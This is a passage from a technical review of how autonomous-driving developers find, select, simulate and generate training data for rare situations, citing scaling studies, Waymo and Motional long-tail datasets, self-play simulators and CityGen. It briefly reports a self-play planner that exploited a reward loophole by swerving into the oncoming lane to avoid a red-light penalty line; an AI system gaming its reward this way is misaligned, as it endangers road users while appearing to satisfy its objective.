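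Some of the evidence that variety beats volume is weaker. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026) compared two models, each trained on 63,000 scenes, on traffic in Miami and Austin. The model trained on two datasets had a lower "surprise" score than the one trained on nuPlan alone, but its training data included other recordings from Miami and Austin, so neither city was new to it. It also scored better than a model trained on 200,000 scenes from those two cities alone, but Jaiswal ran the training on the larger set only once, and it became unstable. The surprise score measures errors in predicting the model's own internal values, not how well it drives.

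### Is scale enough?

The argument for scale is that ordinary driving includes situations nobody thought to look for. Developers can collect more examples of a weakness only once they know about it. Larger datasets also helped models combine familiar situations, and some limits that seemed to come from the data actually came from model size. Baniodeh and colleagues describe scale as key to improving both open-loop and closed-loop performance, but they also ask whether harder training scenarios could teach a model more with less data.

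Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), two professors at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems, make the opposing case in their opinion piece *Driving The Long Tail*. They accept that scale is necessary but argue that it is far too slow for rare dangers. They assume that error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power of −0.1. Reducing the error from one in a hundred to one in a million, a factor of $10^4$, would then take $(10^4)^{1/0.1} = 10^{40}$ times as much data.

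They attribute such small exponents to the long tail of rare situations. Assuming that the frequency of the $i$-th most common situation is proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ greater than 1, they derive an exponent of $(\beta-1)/2\beta$. For $\beta = 1.25$, this gives 0.1. As $\beta$ approaches 1, rare situations make up more of the driving and the model learns more slowly.

The figure of $10^{40}$ is unreliable. The same calculation with ONE-Drive's exponent of 0.188 gives about $10^{21}$, and both numbers extrapolate a trend far beyond any measurement. Average error is also not the same as crash risk. But even $10^{21}$ is impractically large, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact exponent.

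Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also warn that good average performance can hide rare situations in which a system fails every time, such as when a motorcyclist is lying in the road. They propose searching for such failures and training on many variations of each, using a Mobileye tool called Meteor. Mobileye has a commercial interest in this approach, and the article gives no measurements of how much it improves driving.

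The controlled comparisons mostly support the view that a model learns more per recording from selected data. But developers usually need a large collection to select from, so the comparisons do not show that a small, targeted dataset could replace a large one. A situation that occurs once in a million miles would appear only five or six times in the 5.6 million miles that Waymo used. It would probably be missing from the 400,000 km (about 250,000 miles) recorded for the NVIDIA study.

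## How do developers find and collect the cases their data lack?

To find and fill gaps in their data, developers list the situations a dataset must contain, search fleet recordings for unusual events, label scenes on which their models disagree, choose recordings that resemble the place where the car will drive next, and add data from elsewhere. All of these methods need a way to recognize a gap, such as an engineer's list, a search rule or the model itself.

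### Lists of required situations

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm describe the most systematic method in their framework for dataset safety. Before recording any data, engineers define where and when the system must work and what it must do there. They turn each of these points into a requirement for the dataset, and later check the finished dataset against it.

One sample requirement is that a dataset contain at least 10,000 images, all fully labelled. But 10,000 fully labelled images of one sunny street would meet it, so reviewers also have to judge whether the number is large enough to represent the intended driving conditions. To ensure breadth, a requirement has to set a separate minimum for each condition, such as pedestrians at night or in rain.

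A requirement can also create a gap in the data. In another of the framework's examples, a requirement limits the dataset to pedestrians who are at most 70% hidden. This keeps out doubtful labels, but it also excludes cases such as a child almost completely hidden behind a parked car.

Abbaspour and colleagues borrow hazard analysis methods from other industries to find requirements missing from the list. In a hazard and operability study, experts go through the planned dataset with guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong". For example, "no" leads them to check whether the dataset lacks pedestrians at night. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to possible causes in the data. The guideword method takes a lot of work and relies on expert judgement, while fault trees need a hazard that somebody has already identified. Both methods therefore cover only cases that someone has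 thought of, as Pomerleau's artificial training scenes did.

Even a complete list of conditions leaves out most of their combinations. The five factors in Mallak and Maalouf's simulator tests give 96 combinations in principle (2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2). Ten factors with four values each give $4^{10}$, or about a million. Recording each combination a hundred times for 20 seconds would take about 580,000 hours, more than the 447,000 hours in Waymo's scaling study. A real fleet would need far longer, because it encounters some combinations much less often than others.

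Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values. Ten factors with four values each have 720 such pairs, and each recording shows 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen recordings could cover them all. These would include rain at night and a left turn at night, but not necessarily a left turn on a rainy night. One recording of each pair may be enough for a test, but training a network takes many more.

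### Searching fleet recordings

A fleet of cars encounters situations that nobody thought to list, but it records too much video for people to watch. Developers therefore use triggers, which are rules that mark a moment for saving or review. Typical triggers are hard braking, a driver taking over from the system, and disagreement between the driver and a model that runs in the car without controlling it.

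Each of these triggers misses some events and raises false alarms. Hard braking misses hazards that the driver didn't react to. A takeover may only mean that the driver was nervous. A silent model's output may differ from the driver's action even when both are safe.

Abbaspour and colleagues call this process a data flywheel. The system flags likely errors during use, people or programs label them correctly, and developers retrain the model and send it back to the cars. They report that Tesla had collected over 9 billion miles of supervised driving for this purpose by early 2026. At Waymo, a separate "critic" model flags poor driving in more than 100 million autonomous miles, and the flagged cases go into a simulator for further training. This account is second-hand and omits the thresholds for flagging an event, the share of driving each company keeps, and the number of events the search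 misses.

Waymo has disclosed more about how it found the cases in its long-tail dataset, WOD-E2E. Xu and colleagues wrote rules for most of the dataset's categories, such as an oncoming vehicle that cuts across the car's path, a cyclist who loses control nearby, or an emergency vehicle that blocks the road. The rules use automatic labels for objects, their movements and the map. The researchers describe the rules in words but don't give the numerical limits. For certain rare objects, they had Gemini, Google's AI model, search the database instead.

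Human reviewers accepted 30% of the miles that the rules picked out from 6.4 million miles of logs. The other 70%, about 4,800 miles, were false alarms, but they were less than 0.1% of the ordinary driving in the logs. When the target cases are this rare, even a very selective filter produces mostly false alarms, so human review remains necessary.

The 30% figure also does not measure how much the filter missed, because reviewers saw only what it had selected. If it missed as much long-tail driving as it found, the rejected recordings would contain about one long-tail mile in every 3,100. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a reviewer would have to watch about 100 hours of rejected driving to expect to find one such mile.

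### Letting an AI model judge the recordings

Motional, a robotaxi company, used an AI model to search its logs more broadly. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut the logs into 30-second clips and had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the difficulty of each from 1 to 10, using the front camera. Human experts then reviewed the clips rated 5 or higher and confirmed 81.72% of them as long-tail scenes. That is much higher than Waymo's 30%, but the two teams defined the long tail differently, so the gap does not prove that Motional's filter is better.

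nuReasoning includes a clip only if an unusual event changes what the car does, for example by making it brake, yield or change lanes. This rule excludes odd scenery that has no bearing on driving, but it also excludes unusual scenes in which the car should drive on normally, such as the roadside construction sites in Fail2Drive. A model trained only on the included clips might learn to react to every strange object. The dataset probably also lacks hazards that the driver overlooked and hazards visible only from the side or rear cameras.

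Kannan (2026) reports in Motional's announcement, *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, that the 105 hours in the dataset came from 10,000 hours of human driving. Motional therefore kept about 1%, some 30 times the share that Waymo kept, but it defined long-tail scenes differently and started with logs that its engineers had already filtered. Kannan also mentions millions of miles of driving, which would take more than 10,000 hours at city speeds, so the 10,000 hours may be what remained after the first filter. If so, long-tail scenes make up less than 1% of Motional's driving.

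### Disagreement between models

A model can help developers find gaps in its training data if its outputs show when a scene is unfamiliar. A single network's confidence is an unreliable sign of this, because it may be high even when the network is wrong. Filos, Tigas and colleagues instead trained several networks on the same demonstrations in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020). The networks' predictions should agree on scenes that resemble many in the demonstrations, and they tend to differ on other scenes.

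Each network $k$ gives a planned path $y$ a probability $q_k(y \mid x)$, its estimate of how likely an expert would be to drive that path in scene $x$. The measure of unfamiliarity is the variance of the logarithms of these probabilities across the networks:

$$u(y) = \operatorname{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y \mid x)\big]$$

The planner can also use the disagreement to choose a cautious path. In the most pessimistic version of the method, it judges every path by the lowest score that any network gives it, and picks the path for which this score is highest:

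$$y^* = \arg\max_y \min_k \log q_k(y \mid x)$$

An example with invented scores shows how this works. Three networks consider what to do about an unfamiliar obstacle.

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Lowest score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve left | −1 | −9 | −8 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Swerve right | −8 | −1 | −9 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Stop | −3 | −3 | −4 | −4 | 0.2 |

On their own, network 1 would swerve left and network 2 right. The pessimistic rule stops the car, because no network gives stopping a very low probability. The high variance for the other two paths marks the scene as unfamiliar.

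When the uncertainty is too great for any path to look safe, AdaRIP, an extension of the method, gets a decision from a human expert and learns from it. It therefore needs fewer expert decisions than DAgger, which requires one for every situation the model reaches.

On nuScenes recordings, the pessimistic rule reduced the error at the end of the predicted path from 8.22 m to 7.45 m in Boston and from 8.91 m to 8.09 m in Singapore, compared with a similar single network. Caution does not explain all of this gain, because Filos and colleagues also got lower errors than the single network, 7.92 m and 8.39 m, when they judged each path by its highest score instead. These tests were open-loop, but the researchers also built CARNOVEL, a set of unfamiliar scenes in the CARLA simulator, and report that their methods did better there than all the others they tested.

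Developers who use disagreement between networks to choose what data to collect can miss important cases, because networks trained on the same recordings may learn the same shortcut and give the same wrong answer. They may also label scenes that improve the networks little, because networks can disagree when several responses are reasonable.

The second problem can be serious. In a 2026 study by Dimlioglu and colleagues, the clips the model was least certain about helped a planner much less than randomly chosen clips did. Their measure of uncertainty may differ from disagreement between networks, so the result does not rule out the approach of Filos and colleagues. But it suggests that uncertainty works better for finding candidate clips than as the only reason to add them.

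Uncertainty is also useful after a car goes into service. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend monitoring it, along with how much new camera images differ from the training images, because correct labels for new driving arrive late or never. A sudden rise in either could prompt developers to collect data from a particular road or season.

### Matching the data to a new city

Sometimes a developer already has recordings from the city where the car will drive next, but no labels for them. Test-Time Coverage (TTCov), a method developed at NVIDIA, uses such recordings to decide which older clips to train on. Chang, Shen and colleagues, in *Test-Time Coverage*, proceed in four steps:

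1. A language model lists facts that matter for driving, each as a short statement such as "the road is wet" or "pedestrian crosses crosswalk".
2. A vision-language model describes each recording from the target city. The program breaks the descriptions into similar statements, removes details such as colours and street names, merges synonyms, and adds any new statements to the list.
3. The program counts how often each statement applies in the target city, which gives a target distribution $p^*$.
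4. It describes the clips in the training pool in the same way, then repeatedly adds the clip that brings the selected set closest to the target, until the set reaches the planned size.

The distance between the target and the distribution $\hat{p}_S$ of the selected set $S$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_L p^*(L)\,\log\frac{p^*(L)}{\hat{p}_S(L)}$$

The sum runs over all statements $L$. Suppose there are only three: the car stops at a light, the road is wet, and a tram crosses. Their shares are 60%, 30% and 10% in the target city but 80%, 19% and 1% in the selected set, so $D$ is 0.19. Adding clips with trams until the shares are 76%, 19% and 5% reduces $D$ to 0.06. The ratio inside the logarithm is also the weight used in importance weighting, but TTCov adds real recordings instead of counting the same few trams more heavily.

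Chang and colleagues tested the method with recordings from nuPlan and the planner Latent TransFuser. They used a set of difficult NAVSIMv2 scenes as the target and added one city to it at a time. They compared TTCov with Coreset, which picks clips that are as varied as possible, and SSE, which removes clips with similar content. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Method | Pittsburgh, first round | Pittsburgh, after adding Las Vegas | Las Vegas |
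|---|---|---|---|
| Coreset | 15.72 | 20.29 | 29.69 |
| SSE | 15.78 | 19.91 | 31.18 |
| TTCov | 20.23 | 21.94 | 38.11 |

TTCov clearly led in each city when that city was new. Its lead in Pittsburgh then shrank from about 4.5 points to less than 2 as the other methods also gained more data.

Matching the training data to the target mattered less when the target was all four cities. For a training set as large as NAVSIM's standard one, random selection scored 20.15, Coreset 23.63 and TTCov 24.42, so selecting for variety alone achieved about four-fifths of TTCov's gain over random selection. With half as much data, Coreset scored slightly higher than TTCov (20.77 against 20.62). NAVSIM's own training set, which people had filtered using labels, scored 24.70.

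Chang and colleagues improved the score by giving rare statements extra weight, even though the selected set then matched the target distribution less closely. The divergence rose from 0.15 to 0.21, while the score rose from 24.42 to 26.15. The test consists of difficult scenes, in which rare events probably matter out of proportion to their frequency.

The test favours TTCov in two ways. The method chose training data to resemble the scenes on which the researchers then scored the planner, although it used no labels from them. A developer could do this with sample drives from a new city, but the car would later meet scenes that were not in the sample. The pool also included other drives in the target cities, which a company entering a city for the first time would not have. Poh and colleagues have shown how much a planner can gain from having seen the same streets.

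Chang and colleagues acknowledge that TTCov cannot look for an extremely rare case that is missing from both the target recordings and the language model's knowledge. Even if the list includes a rare case, the method can only choose among clips already recorded.

### The style of the demonstrations

Finding more scenes helps little if the demonstrations in them are hard to learn from. In CARLA, for example, the expert program may brake for a pedestrian that the model cannot yet see.

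In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) made the expert brake later and more sharply, so that it stopped about 4 m from a pedestrian who was by then in clear view. Models that learned from the adjusted expert hit pedestrians about a quarter as often, although the expert's own collision rate did not change. The data still covered the same kinds of situations, so the gain came from demonstrations in which the reason for braking was visible.

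The later braking suits a simulator better than a real street, where a careful driver slows down before a child appears from behind a van. Even in the simulator, the model sometimes failed to brake at night for a pedestrian who became visible only in the headlights. Zimmerlin and colleagues suggest that the expert would have braked earlier, so the model had no examples of a pedestrian suddenly appearing so close.

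### Which frames to keep

Zimmerlin and colleagues also tested a common way to correct an unbalanced dataset. Their model chooses among eight target speeds, and its original training gave more common speeds less weight. Braking to a stop, the most common choice, had a weight of 0.29, while a target of 16 m/s had a weight of 4.76. Missing that target therefore counted about 16 times as much as failing to brake.

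Without the weights, the average driving score over three training runs rose from 82 to 85. The weights had reduced the influence of the frequent class, which includes both waiting at a red light and stopping for a pedestrian. Most frames of a car waiting at a red light are redundant, but a frame in which it stops for a pedestrian is among the most important in the dataset. Frequency is a useful guide to importance only if the categories separate routine moments from critical ones.

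Developers can instead judge each frame by whether it adds something new. Zimmerlin and colleagues kept every frame in which the expert's target speed changed by more than 0.1 m/s from the previous frame, or the direction to any point on the planned path changed by more than 0.5°. They also kept a random 14% of the rest. This left about half the dataset, so they trained for twice as many passes to keep the total amount of training about the same.

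The model scored 5.6 on CARLA's official test when trained on the smaller dataset and 5.2 when trained on the full one. The difference is small, but it shows that this model did not need half the frames. The filter removes most of a long wait at a red light but keeps the moment when the car sets off, so it might also reduce the inertia problem, though the study did not test this. The filter cannot add new situations, and it would discard most of a long wait at a blocked road, where the model needs to learn to stand still.

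### Adding data from other places

Several recent public datasets cover either more places or more rare events. The table compares them with Open X-AV, a project that pools existing datasets.

| Dataset | Size | Places | How the makers chose the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Physical AI | 1,727 hours | 25 countries, over 2,500 cities | For wide geographic coverage |
| WOD-E2E (Waymo) | 4,021 clips of 20 s | 12 US cities, names withheld | Rules and Gemini, then human review |
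| KITScenes LongTail | 1,000 clips of 9 s (2.5 hours) | Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest | Conditions that are uncommon in nuScenes, plus hand-picked events |
| nuReasoning (Motional) | 20,000 clips of 20 s (about 105 hours) | Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and others | Gemini's difficulty rating, a change in the car's behaviour, then expert review |
| Open X-AV | About 88 hours | Places in three real datasets and CARLA's towns | A different rule for each dataset |

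NVIDIA's collection is by far the broadest geographically. According to NVIDIA's *Which AV training datasets include driving footage from more than 20 countries* (2026), it contains 310,895 20-second clips. If these were spread evenly, each city would have about 40 minutes of driving, enough to show what its streets look like but probably few of its rare events. NVIDIA had earlier announced plans to cover the United States and two dozen European countries, which matches the dataset's total of 25. If it kept to that plan, the dataset has no driving from Asia, Africa or South America.

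WOD-E2E, by contrast, has few hours of driving but a high share of difficult scenes. Xu and colleagues give its length as about 12 hours, although 4,021 clips of 20 seconds come to about 22. Some of its cities appear only in the test set, so it also measures how well models handle new places. Because Waymo withholds the cities' names, outside researchers cannot easily check whether another training dataset covers the same streets.

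In an internal Waymo test, training on the long-tail dataset WOD-E2E raised a planner's rating only from 7.14 to 7.22. The rating compares the planned path with three paths that people have scored from 0 to 10, and a plan far from all three gets 4. Giving the planner images from more cameras added another 0.08, the same gain as from the long-tail data.

Whether a driving condition counts as rare depends on the dataset used for comparison. For KITScenes LongTail, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, treated conditions outside the most common 80% in nuScenes as long-tail. Any night drive qualifies because nuScenes consists mostly of daytime scenes, and overtaking at more than 100 km/h qualifies because no car in nuScenes drove faster than about 60 km/h. Both are everyday driving in Germany, but nuScenes has few or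 no examples of them for a model to learn from.

The dataset is more useful for testing than for training, since its training part lasts only 75 minutes. Wagner and colleagues ran seven driving models on the test scenes without further training. The models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 5.06 out of 10, where 4 means a reasonable path that ignores the navigation instruction.

nuReasoning is larger than the other two long-tail datasets, but much of it comes from familiar places. Huang and colleagues name Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston, while Kannan lists Singapore instead of Boston. Of these, only Los Angeles is missing from nuPlan. A developer who already uses nuPlan would therefore gain many rare events but only one new city. Huang and colleagues report that adding the dataset's written explanations to training improved planning, but this measures the value of the explanations,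 not of the rare scenes.

### Pooling datasets

Developers can combine datasets to gain breadth, but the datasets' cameras and labels differ. In *Open X-AV*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues combined 42 hours from CARLA, 30 from NAVSIM, 4 from Waymo's older perception dataset and 12 from WOD-E2E. They cropped and padded the images to reduce the differences between cameras, but lens distortion and mounting position still varied.

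The network first learned to perceive streets using one or more of the other datasets, then learned to plan using WOD-E2E. The table gives its rating on WOD-E2E's validation scenes, where the human drivers' paths scored 8.10.

| Data for the first stage | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 7.52 |
| CARLA | 7.75 |
| NAVSIM | 7.81 |
| Waymo's perception dataset | 7.85 |
| All three | 7.84 |

Every additional dataset helped, but four hours of Waymo data were as useful as all 76 hours together, probably because they came from cameras similar to those in WOD-E2E. The total number of training steps was also fixed, so adding CARLA and NAVSIM left fewer steps for the better-matched data. In Waymo's 2025 driving challenge, the version that used only Waymo's perception data in the first stage scored higher than one that used all the datasets (7.71 against 7.59).

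Adding labels from the other datasets did not help in the second stage, when the network learned to plan. Ratings were between 7.76 and 7.84, compared with 7.84 for WOD-E2E alone. Nguyen and colleagues ran the first stage only once for each combination, so differences of a few hundredths are not reliable. They also tested only on WOD-E2E, which favours data that resemble it. Datasets that add little on this test might still help a car with different cameras or in another country.

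Xu and colleagues compared the entries in the same challenge and concluded that extra datasets clearly help planners built on language models but do little for other kinds. The scores they report do not establish this. AutoVLA, a language-based planner trained on three datasets, scored 7.556, while HMVLM, which used only WOD-E2E, scored 7.736. The best entry, Poutine, scored 7.986 with two datasets, but its developers had also used reinforcement learning to train it directly on the challenge's rating.

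## Can simulation, generated scenes or general pretraining fill the gaps?

Simulation, generated scenes and general pretraining each add a different kind of breadth. Simulators can supply dangerous situations and recoveries from mistakes in any quantity, but only on the roads and in the scenarios that somebody built. Image generators can redraw familiar streets in another city's style, but they mostly recombine their training data. Pretraining on internet data can help a model recognize objects missing from driving data, but photographs of a blocked road do not show how to drive when approaching one.

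### Demonstrations that a student can follow

An expert program can generate as much driving data in CARLA as a developer wants, yet models trained to imitate it drive much worse than it does. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this gap to information that the expert has and the student model lacks. PDM-Lite, a common expert program, may brake for a cyclist hidden from the student's cameras, or turn across traffic with a tiny margin because it has the oncoming car's exact speed. The student's camera images show no reason for the braking, so training may link it to something else in view.

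Nguyen and colleagues limited the expert to what the student can observe. Their version ignores road users outside the cameras' view, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and brakes for visible hazards nearby even if an exact forecast shows no collision. When it turns across traffic, it treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are. (The later-braking expert of Zimmerlin and colleagues had dealt with one case of the same problem.)

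They then trained the same model on the same amount of data from the same places. Next, they changed how the model receives its navigation target, a point on the route ahead. With the older design, the model tended to steer straight at this point even when an obstacle was in the way. The table gives driving scores after each change.

| Change, added to those above | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
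| Original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Expert limited to what the student can observe | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point processed together with the scene | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |

The gains are larger on Longest6 v2 because its routes are about 2 km long, compared with 150 m for Bench2Drive, and longer routes give a model more chances to make mistakes. The original and adjusted experts both score 73 on Longest6 v2, so the first improvement came from demonstrations that were easier to imitate, not from better expert driving or more places.

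With 73 hours of more varied training data instead of 40, and with radar added, the model scored 62 on Longest6 v2 and 95 on Bench2Drive. But its performance still depended on which towns were in the training data. In Town13, another CARLA town, it scored 14.65 when trained on data that included the town and 4.04 when trained on data that didn't. The expert scored 58.5.

This appears to contradict Löwens and colleagues, who withheld two CARLA towns from DrivoR and saw almost no change. The length of the test may explain the difference, because a drop in reliability that hardly shows on a short route can greatly reduce the chance of completing a long one without a mistake. Town13's routes average 12.4 km and contain about 100 scenarios each. A model that handles 98% of scenarios correctly has a 13% chance of getting through 100 without a mistake, and one that handles 95% has a 0.6% chance.

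CARLA data also helped on real recordings. Nguyen and colleagues rendered simulated scenes with the camera positions of each real dataset and trained a camera-only version of their model on these scenes as well as the real data. Its score rose from 85.4 to 86.4 on NAVSIMv1, from 28.3 to 31.4 on NAVSIMv2, and from 7.51 to 7.76 on WOD-E2E. From the simulated data, they used only the labels for what was in the scene, not the expert's driving, because its style differs from that of human drivers. The gains therefore show that simulated data can help a model perceive real streets, but the experiment did not test whether simulated demonstrations can teach it to drive on them.

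### More routes from the same simulator

CARLA's usual training routes offer little variety. Many models learn from short routes with one scripted scenario each, such as an accident ahead. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* that one scenario appears only six times, while others appear 40 times. Developers often repeat the rare scenarios during training, but this only shows the model the same junctions again.

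Holtz and colleagues wrote a program that finds new places for each scenario. For example, a scenario where someone opens a parked car's door needs a parking lane on the right and an oncoming lane on the left. The program searches every CARLA map for suitable places, plans a route of random length through one of them, and varies details such as the gaps between cars. The paper gives the number of possible combinations as over a million, while its supplement says over 100,000. The researchers recorded 8,000 of them because producing sensor data takes substantial resources.

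Adding these routes raised the model's success rate on Bench2Drive from 55.3% to 72.7% overall, and from 47% to 77% on routes where the car has to give way. The amount and variety of data increased together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

How much the extra data helped also depended on the type of planner. A planner that outputs a single best guess improved more slowly beyond about 8,000 routes. A diffusion planner, which starts from random noise and refines it into one of several plausible paths, kept improving up to the largest dataset, about 16,000 routes. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the single guess with the lowest squared error goes straight into it, whereas a diffusion planner can choose a side. The type of planner, rather than the data, may therefore explain part of the plateaus that Zheng and colleagues and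 Naumann and colleagues found in closed-loop driving.

Holtz and colleagues also got a large gain without any new routes. Their model first builds a grid of 10,000 cells around the car. When they compressed this to 375 before passing it to the planner, the success rate rose from 36.4% to 57.4%, although the average path error barely changed. They suspect that the detailed grid let the planner memorize landmarks.

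The model still used some shortcuts after training on the larger dataset. In one scenario, it ran a red light as soon as the pedestrians had crossed. The program also relies on CARLA's existing scenarios, so it can put an accident on many new streets but can't produce a completely blocked road until somebody writes that scenario.

### Learning to drive from copies of itself

Self-play needs no demonstrations. Copies of one network control all the road users in a simulator, and the network learns by trial and error from what happens to each of them. As the network improves, the traffic around it does too. Wang and colleagues used this method to adapt a planner from Boston to Singapore. A year earlier, a team at Apple had used it to train a planner from scratch (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*).

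The Gigaflow simulator completed 1.6 billion km of driving in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Its developers estimate a cost of less than $5 per million km, or under $8,000 in total. The simulation can run this fast because the network receives the positions of lanes and road users instead of camera images.

The variety comes mainly from randomness. The simulator has only eight maps, with 136 km of road in total, but it stretches, skews and mirrors them. It rewards each road user for reaching its goals, keeping to its lane and obeying traffic lights, and penalises it for collisions, using weights drawn at random. Some drivers are therefore cautious, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The network receives only the weights of the car it is controlling, so it has to cope with neighbours whose behaviour it can't predict.

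Traffic jams and blocked roads arise in this simulation without being scripted. In a test where an obstruction closed all but one lane of a highway, the cars merged reliably only after about 90 million km of training. Most of the simulated driving is still uneventful, so the training program discards up to 80% of the recorded moments, those in which the chosen action turned out about as well as expected.

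The planner beat specialized planners on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymo's recorded scenes, without any human driving in its training data. The CARLA result is the weakest evidence of breadth, since the eight training maps are variants of CARLA's own. On Waymo's scenes, the planner had 187 collisions in 44,097 runs, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided five. They report more than 3 million km between incidents in their own simulator, but every other road user there was a copy of the planner, set to put safety first.

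### Where self-play is narrow

A planner trained only alongside copies of itself may learn habits that work with those copies but confuse people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving data is needed to correct this. They first trained a small network to imitate human drivers, then ran self-play with a penalty for departing too far from that network's choices. The table shows how often each planner caused a collision when the other road users followed recorded human paths.

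| Training method | Human driving used | Collisions caused |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% |

Half an hour of human driving cut these collisions by two thirds, and 30 hours did no better. The penalty made the car leave the road more often, in 1.4% of runs instead of 0.6%. In the 200 hardest scenes, the planners with the penalty still caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of runs. The recorded road users cannot react, so some of these collisions may have been unavoidable.

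The method needs more data than the half hour may suggest. Cornelisse and colleagues replaced most of the demonstrations with self-play, but they started every round from a recorded Waymo scene, using its map and the starting positions of its road users. Gigaflow needs no recordings, because it places its road users at random.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two planners on a real map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 km of lanes. The planners scored about 30 on CARLA's test routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Some cars stopped halfway through tight turns, and the researchers suspect that the training map lacked such turns. But the gap has many other causes. The planners' networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and learned from 57 and 630 years of simulated driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. Most of the red-light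 violations came from a difference between the two simulators' rules.

Some of the violations exposed a loophole in the reward. The training simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalizes the planner for crossing it. The planner learned to drive around the line by swinging into the oncoming lane. Human demonstrations probably would not have taught it this, because people don't drive that way. Self-play fills gaps in the data, but it depends on a reward that people have to specify, which can also have gaps.

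More simulated driving does not automatically produce more varied behaviour. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that longer self-play alone did not prepare planners for traffic controlled by a different program, and recommends randomising the reward weights, as Gigaflow does. *SHRED* (2026) notes that even Gigaflow uses the same equations to move pedestrians, cyclists and cars, and picks their goals in the same way. Those equations describe a steered vehicle, so a simulated pedestrian can't step sideways off the kerb.

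### From simulated boxes to real cameras

A real car has to find lanes and road users in its sensor data, a step that Gigaflow leaves out. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues add camera input in three steps in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026). First, they train a teacher model by self-play with exact positions. A student model then drives all the cars in a simple rendered world, where road users are plain boxes, and learns from the teacher's outputs as in DAgger. Finally, they retrain only the part of the student that processes images, using pairs of real and simulated views of the same scene.

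In HUGSIM, a simulator that rebuilds real streets photorealistically, the student scored 38.5 without ever imitating a human path. DrivoR, a planner of the same design trained on human driving, scored 35.7. The student did much better on scenes of medium difficulty (51.9 against 34.6) but worse on the most extreme ones (21.6 against 32.5). Self-play gave the student practice in traffic, but it takes place in a world of boxes, so unusual-looking objects still have to come from real images.

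### Redrawing Singapore as Boston

Generated images address the opposite problem, since they change how a street looks but not the driving. CityGen, a generator by Qian and colleagues, starts with the layout $M$ of a recorded Singapore scene, which contains the lanes and the boxes around road users as each camera would see them. It combines this layout with a caption $y$ that a vision-language model wrote for unlabelled video from Boston, and produces images of the Singapore layout in a Boston style. The original labels still apply because nothing has moved.

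The generator is a diffusion model. In training, a program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to compressed images, and the network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict that noise from the noisy image $Z_t$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(Z_t, t \mid y, M) - \epsilon \big\rVert^2$$

Here $t$ indicates how much noise the image contains. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the caption and layout.

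Qian and colleagues measured the benefit on CityTransfer-Bench, their own split of nuScenes, with training data from Singapore and test data from Boston. They trained the models first on the generated images and then on real Singapore images. They scored detection by average precision and segmentation by the overlap between the predicted and true layouts.

| Training data | Detection | Segmentation | Path error (m) | Collisions |
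|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Singapore only | 10.2 | 43.5 | 1.045 | 0.442% |
| With Boston-style pictures | 13.1 | 50.8 | 0.984 | 0.350% |
| With Singapore-style pictures | 11.2 | 46.1 | 1.169 | 0.436% |
| Real data from both cities | 16.5 | 76.0 | 0.871 | 0.373% |

The Boston-style pictures closed 46% of the gap in detection to a model trained on real data from both cities, 23% of the gap in segmentation and 35% in path error. The model with real data from both cities was probably trained on the same Boston streets it was tested on, so part of its lead may come from memorized places. The model with generated pictures had fewer collisions than the one with real Boston data, which suggests that such small differences in collision rates are mostly noise.

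Generated pictures in the Singapore style improved detection slightly but led to a larger path error than using no generated pictures. The planner benefited from information from Boston rather than from more pictures like those already in the dataset. CityGen gets that information in advance from unlabelled video, whereas test-time adaptation gets it while the car is driving.

### Can a generator supply what it never saw?

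A generator can add new combinations of street layout and visual style. With 500 layouts and 20 styles, CityGen could produce 10,000 kinds of picture, many of which no car has recorded, but they would still contain only those 500 layouts and 20 styles. All its Boston-style streets keep Singapore's junctions and left-hand traffic. Wang and colleagues' planner struggled in a new city even though it didn't use images, which suggests that changing how streets look would not be enough.

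Objects pose the same problem. If no training image shows a hay bale, the training loss above doesn't reward the generator for producing a convincing one. An engineer can place a box of the right size in the road, but a generator with narrow training data may well fill it with a familiar object, such as a van. A generator pretrained on internet video is more likely to produce a convincing bale, but that breadth comes from the internet, not the driving data.

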